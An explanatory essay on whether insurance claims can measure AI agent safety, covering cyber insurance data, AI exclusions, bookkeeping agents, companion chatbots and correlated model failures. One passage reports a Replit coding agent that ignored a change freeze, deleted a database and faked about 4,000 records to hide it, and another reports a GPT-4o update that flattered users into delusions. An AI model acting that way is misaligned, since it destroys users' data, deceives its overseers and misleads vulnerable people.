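At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, analyzed more than 100,000 policy years of claims from 2021 to March 2025. Many of its customers use a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to the company's network remotely. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* reports that businesses with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely as businesses with no detectable VPN to suffer a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand money. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave* gives ratios of 5.8 for SonicWall VPNs and 5.5 for Palo Alto VPNs.

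At-Bay turned claim counts into rates by adjusting for how common each product is, but this doesn't account for differences between the products' customers. In 2024, businesses with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than three times as many email claims as those under $25 million, according to At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025). The invented example below shows how such differences can affect a ranking of email providers. In it, small companies have 1 email claim per 100 policy years and large ones have 3, whichever provider they use.

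| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 80% of customers | 40% of customers |
| Large companies | 20% of customers | 60% of customers |
| Email claims per 100 policy years | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Provider B has 57% more claims, even though both providers are equally secure. In At-Bay's real data, Microsoft 365 customers had about 59% more email claims than Google Workspace customers. If Microsoft's customers are larger on average, size could explain much of the difference.

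Company size can't so easily explain the VPN result. In 2024, At-Bay's largest customers had about 5.5 times as many ransomware claims as its smallest, according to the index in its *InsurSec Report 2026*. Even if every Cisco and Citrix customer were large and every business without a VPN were small, size would explain a ratio of only about 5.5. Differences in industry could explain more of the gap, though, and a business without a VPN may have fewer systems to attack.

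Data on how the attackers got in is better evidence. At-Bay traced about two-thirds of its customers' ransomware attacks in 2024 to a VPN. Another insurer, Coalition, found that attackers targeted VPNs in 59% of the ransomware incidents where investigators could confirm which technology was targeted, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. These findings are good evidence that VPNs are risky, but weaker evidence for choosing between brands.

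At-Bay's advice to buy round-the-clock monitoring deserves more caution, because At-Bay sells it. None of its monitoring customers filed a claim in 2025 over an attack by Akira, that year's most active ransomware group. But companies that pay for monitoring probably take more care over security in other ways.

### What AI policies cover in 2026

Insurers can't calculate a claim rate for AI if they don't know which claims involve it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that don't mention AI but may still pay for its mistakes. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a safety standard for agents and stands to gain if AI insurance grows.

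Many insurers are responding with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, wrote three for general liability policies because insurers had asked for a way to limit this risk, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. They took effect in January 2026, and each insurer can decide whether to use them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description:

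- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability. The exclusion applies even when a customer doesn't notice that someone else's content came from AI.

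The law firm Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber risk, where insurers first covered losses under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, then sold separate policies. Exclusions make it harder to judge safety from claims records, because the harm continues after insurers stop paying for it. If half of a city's drivers lost their cover for crashes at night, the claim rate would fall even though the streets were no safer.

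Some insurers do sell cover for AI, either as an addition to an existing policy or on its own. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million. What triggers payment determines what a count of claims would measure:

| Type of cover | What triggers payment | What the claims would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Someone else demands compensation | Harm to other people who claim |
| First-party | The insured company loses data, money or working systems | Harm to the company using the AI |
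| Performance guarantee | The AI misses an agreed standard | Missed targets, harmful or not |

Only liability claims resemble those in the Waymo studies. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit ignored an instruction to freeze all changes, deleted a working database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The direct loss fell on the agent's user, so a liability study could miss even a failure this serious.

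Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report the number of AI policies they have sold, the premiums, and the share of premiums paid out in claims. US regulators already collect such figures for cyber insurance. These figures would be a useful start, but to calculate a claim rate per task, insurers would also have to report how much work the AI did.

### A task, a conversation or a year?

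Cyber insurers usually count claims per policy, as Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) does. For an AI agent, this ignores how much work the agent does, just as counting claims per insured car ignores how far each car is driven. A company might try an agent on 1,000 invoices a month, then give it 50,000. Claims per policy could rise sharply even if the agent made half as many mistakes per invoice.

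Trout and colleagues would rather measure usage directly, for example by counting requests to the model or tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). This is better for setting a price, but tokens are a poor unit for judging safety. If a new model writes ten times as much text to process the same invoice and makes the same mistakes, its claims per token fall by 90%.

Conversations vary too much to be a good unit, since one may be a question about opening hours and another may last for months. Tasks are better, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The best unit is a finished piece of work that people also do, such as a filed tax return or a year of bookkeeping for one client.

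AIUC has tried to estimate a failure rate without claims data, using public data to build one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. This is encouraging, but the incident index combines very different harms and depends on which incidents become public. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. There is also no human rate to compare it with.

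Lawsuits are also hard to interpret. AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal. If AI use grew 4.5-fold in that time, lawsuits per unit of use fell by almost half. But patent, copyright and privacy disputes each made up at least a tenth of the cases, and they don't show whether AI does a job more safely than a person.

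Cyber insurance shows that legal tactics alone can greatly change claim rates. Claims under one California privacy law rose from 7% of At-Bay's third-party liability claims in 2023 to 34% in 2025, as lawyers found more kinds of website tracking to sue over. The number of these claims more than doubled in the last year. An AI company could face a similar surge even if its product didn't change.

### A bookkeeping agent

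Bookkeeping is a favorable case for judging agents by insurance claims. Accounting firms commonly carry professional liability insurance, and a client who pays a tax penalty because of a mistake has a measurable loss and someone to blame. Agents often produce wrong results that look plausible, but bank statements provide an independent check on the books.

Suppose human bookkeepers have 4 paid claims per 1,000 client-years (a client-year is one year of one client's books) and an agent has half that rate. As with driverless trucks, showing the difference would take the amount of work in which people would have about 26 paid claims, or 6,500 client-years. An agent serving 10,000 small businesses would do that much work in eight months, though the claims would take longer to arrive because some mistakes are found only in a tax audit.

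Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the work was done earlier. The insurer would therefore have to match each claim to the year of the mistake and the version of the agent that made it.

As with Doctronic's prescription renewals, the agent and the human bookkeepers would need similar clients, and the agent would have to work without an accountant's approval.

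Contracts could also bias the comparison. Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover, sometimes to the fees paid. A business that loses $40,000 might sue its accountant but drop a case against a software company that owes it at most $600. Researchers should compare services with similar liability terms. Otherwise, a software agent could look safer because its contract limits what customers can claim.

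Checking the books directly would be quicker than waiting for claims. If 5% of books kept by people contain a serious error and the agent halves that rate, independent accountants would need to check about 940 sets kept by people and 940 kept by the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Claims could then show which errors cost clients money.

### Companion chatbots

Claims are much less useful for judging psychological harm from a companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. AI companies face a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. These cases may reveal serious failures, but they can't show whether chatbots harm people more often than human companions do.

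No human claim rate is a suitable comparison for companion chatbots. Friends don't normally insure themselves against giving bad advice. Therapists carry malpractice insurance, but they treat patients in limited sessions under professional rules. Many people who use a companion chatbot at 2 a.m. would otherwise be talking to nobody.

It can be impossible to tell from claims even whether an app raises or lowers the number of suicides among its users. Suppose 10 million people use an app, and 1,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. Suppose also that families sue after 2% of deaths.

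| Effect of the app | Deaths | Expected lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Causes 100 deaths | 1,100 | 22 |
| No effect | 1,000 | 20 |
| Prevents 100 deaths | 900 | 18 |

Chance alone often moves a count of 20 by four or five, so you couldn't use the number of lawsuits to tell an app that kills 100 people from one that saves 100. In practice, families are more likely to sue if the chat records show the app encouraging suicide. Lawsuits are therefore useful for finding a specific fault, but their number is an even worse guide to the app's overall effect. A randomized trial could measure distress or self-harm directly, though even a large one might be too small to measure the effect on deaths.

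Insurance records may not include these cases. If a chatbot company's general liability policy contains Verisk's broadest exclusion, its insurer can refuse to pay for a death arising out of generative AI. A study that counted only paid claims, as Swiss Re and Waymo's did, would leave out that death.

### One fault, thousands of customers

An insurer that forecasts cyber claims from one quiet year can badly underestimate the years that follow. At-Bay tracks claims from customers who suffered losses because ransomware hit one of their vendors or clients. On an index where all cyber claims in 2021 equal 100, these claims stood at 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. The high years included mass events, such as the attacks on users of MOVEit, a file transfer program, and on CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers.

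The risk of a particular product can change just as suddenly. In At-Bay's claims up to March 2025, SonicWall's VPNs looked slightly less risky than Cisco's or Citrix's. Akira then began large-scale attacks on companies with SonicWall devices, and At-Bay's ransomware claims rose 53% in the second half of the year. A SonicWall device was present in 86% of Akira's attacks that year.

AI agents have similar weak points because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after about a week because it had made the model so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. Trout and colleagues note that many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup. This helps if a model stops working, but it helps less if the model keeps running and gives bad answers that nobody notices.

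In the invented example below, an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use agents. Each year, 1% of them have a claim for an ordinary mistake, and there is a 2% chance that a faulty model update hits 3,000 of the companies.

| | Ordinary mistakes | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Claims when it happens | 100 a year | 3,000 at once |
| Cost per claim | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost when it happens | $5 million | $300 million |
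| Average cost per year | $5 million | $6 million |

After five years, the insurer has about 500 claims from 50,000 policy years and knows the ordinary claim rate to within about 9%. But there is a 90% chance that no faulty update has happened yet, in which case the record leaves out more than half of the expected cost. The 50,000 policy years give the insurer only five chances to see an event that affects all policyholders at once. If none happens in those five years, the insurer still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a 45% yearly chance of one.

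Insurers know about this risk and reduce their exposure with low policy limits and exclusions for failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now. The exclusions make commercial sense, but they remove the claims that would be most useful for judging the model. They also require an adjuster to work out whether a mistake came from the model or from the software built around it, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

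Policy limits also hide the size of the largest losses. At-Bay's biggest business interruption claim in 2025 was $5 million, the customer's limit, and At-Bay thinks the true cost was probably much higher.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or a loss of control over advanced systems. For comparison, they put US losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion. Claims can't provide a useful failure rate for the larger catastrophes, because society needs to prevent even the first one.

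### Could insurers regulate AI?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could make AI safer because they lose money when it fails. An insurer can refuse reckless customers, require tests and charge less to those with good safeguards. Insurers have done this before with electrical equipment. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fires it caused, and the lab's mark later became a common condition for insurance.

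Anesthesia is a closer precedent. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled their closed claims and used them to develop safer practices. The insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine probably contributed.

Insurers can also estimate a risk well with few claims. Nuclear insurers, who relied heavily on engineers and site inspections, once put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years. That proved to be the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report at the time put the chance at 1 in 20,000.

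For AI, Trout and colleagues would replace much of the missing claims data with tests. Their formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, adjusts for the system, its sector and the risk of shared faults, and divides by one minus the profit margin. If tests suggest that a bookkeeping agent makes 2 costly errors per 1,000 client-years, at $30,000 each, the expected cost is $60 per client-year. An insurer that adds 20% for shared faults and wants a 10% profit margin would charge $60 × 1.2 / 0.9 = $80. If shared faults add as much to the cost as in the example above, the multiplier should be 2.2 and the price $147. Neither price is based on claims, so neither is independent evidence that the agent is safe.

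*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the same gap by linking the losses an insurer would have to cover to records of what an agent does, where it works and what its customer could lose. This could be a good way to set early prices, but insurers would still need claims to learn whether agents that did well in tests went on to cause less harm.

By the time insurers have the claims to judge software agents, those agents may be out of date. Trout and colleagues note that claims can take a year or more to affect insurers' decisions. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

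Competition is a harder problem. If one insurer demands an expensive audit and another asks for a short questionnaire, many customers will choose the questionnaire. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore identify market pressures that limit how much insurers can improve security. Trout and colleagues largely agree. They think cyber insurers could have lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 by insisting earlier on basic controls, such as a second login step.

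It is also unclear how much cyber insurance has reduced harm. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. The difference could mean that insurers helped their customers limit losses, or that they chose customers who were already careful.

Competition also discourages insurers from sharing the data needed to find out. US law allows them to pool claims, but major cyber insurers didn't form a partnership to do so until 2021. Trout and colleagues hope that AI insurers will be more willing, because data on AI quickly lose their commercial value. But a few months' advantage may still be worth protecting, so they also want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. Mandatory disclosure is more dependable and would include harms that no policy covers.

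Insurers also have little reason to prevent losses they don't pay for, such as deaths arising out of generative AI when a policy excludes them. Nearly every state requires drivers to carry insurance. Unless the law also requires chatbot companies to insure against such deaths, insurers could end up regulating bookkeeping agents quite well but companion chatbots hardly at all.
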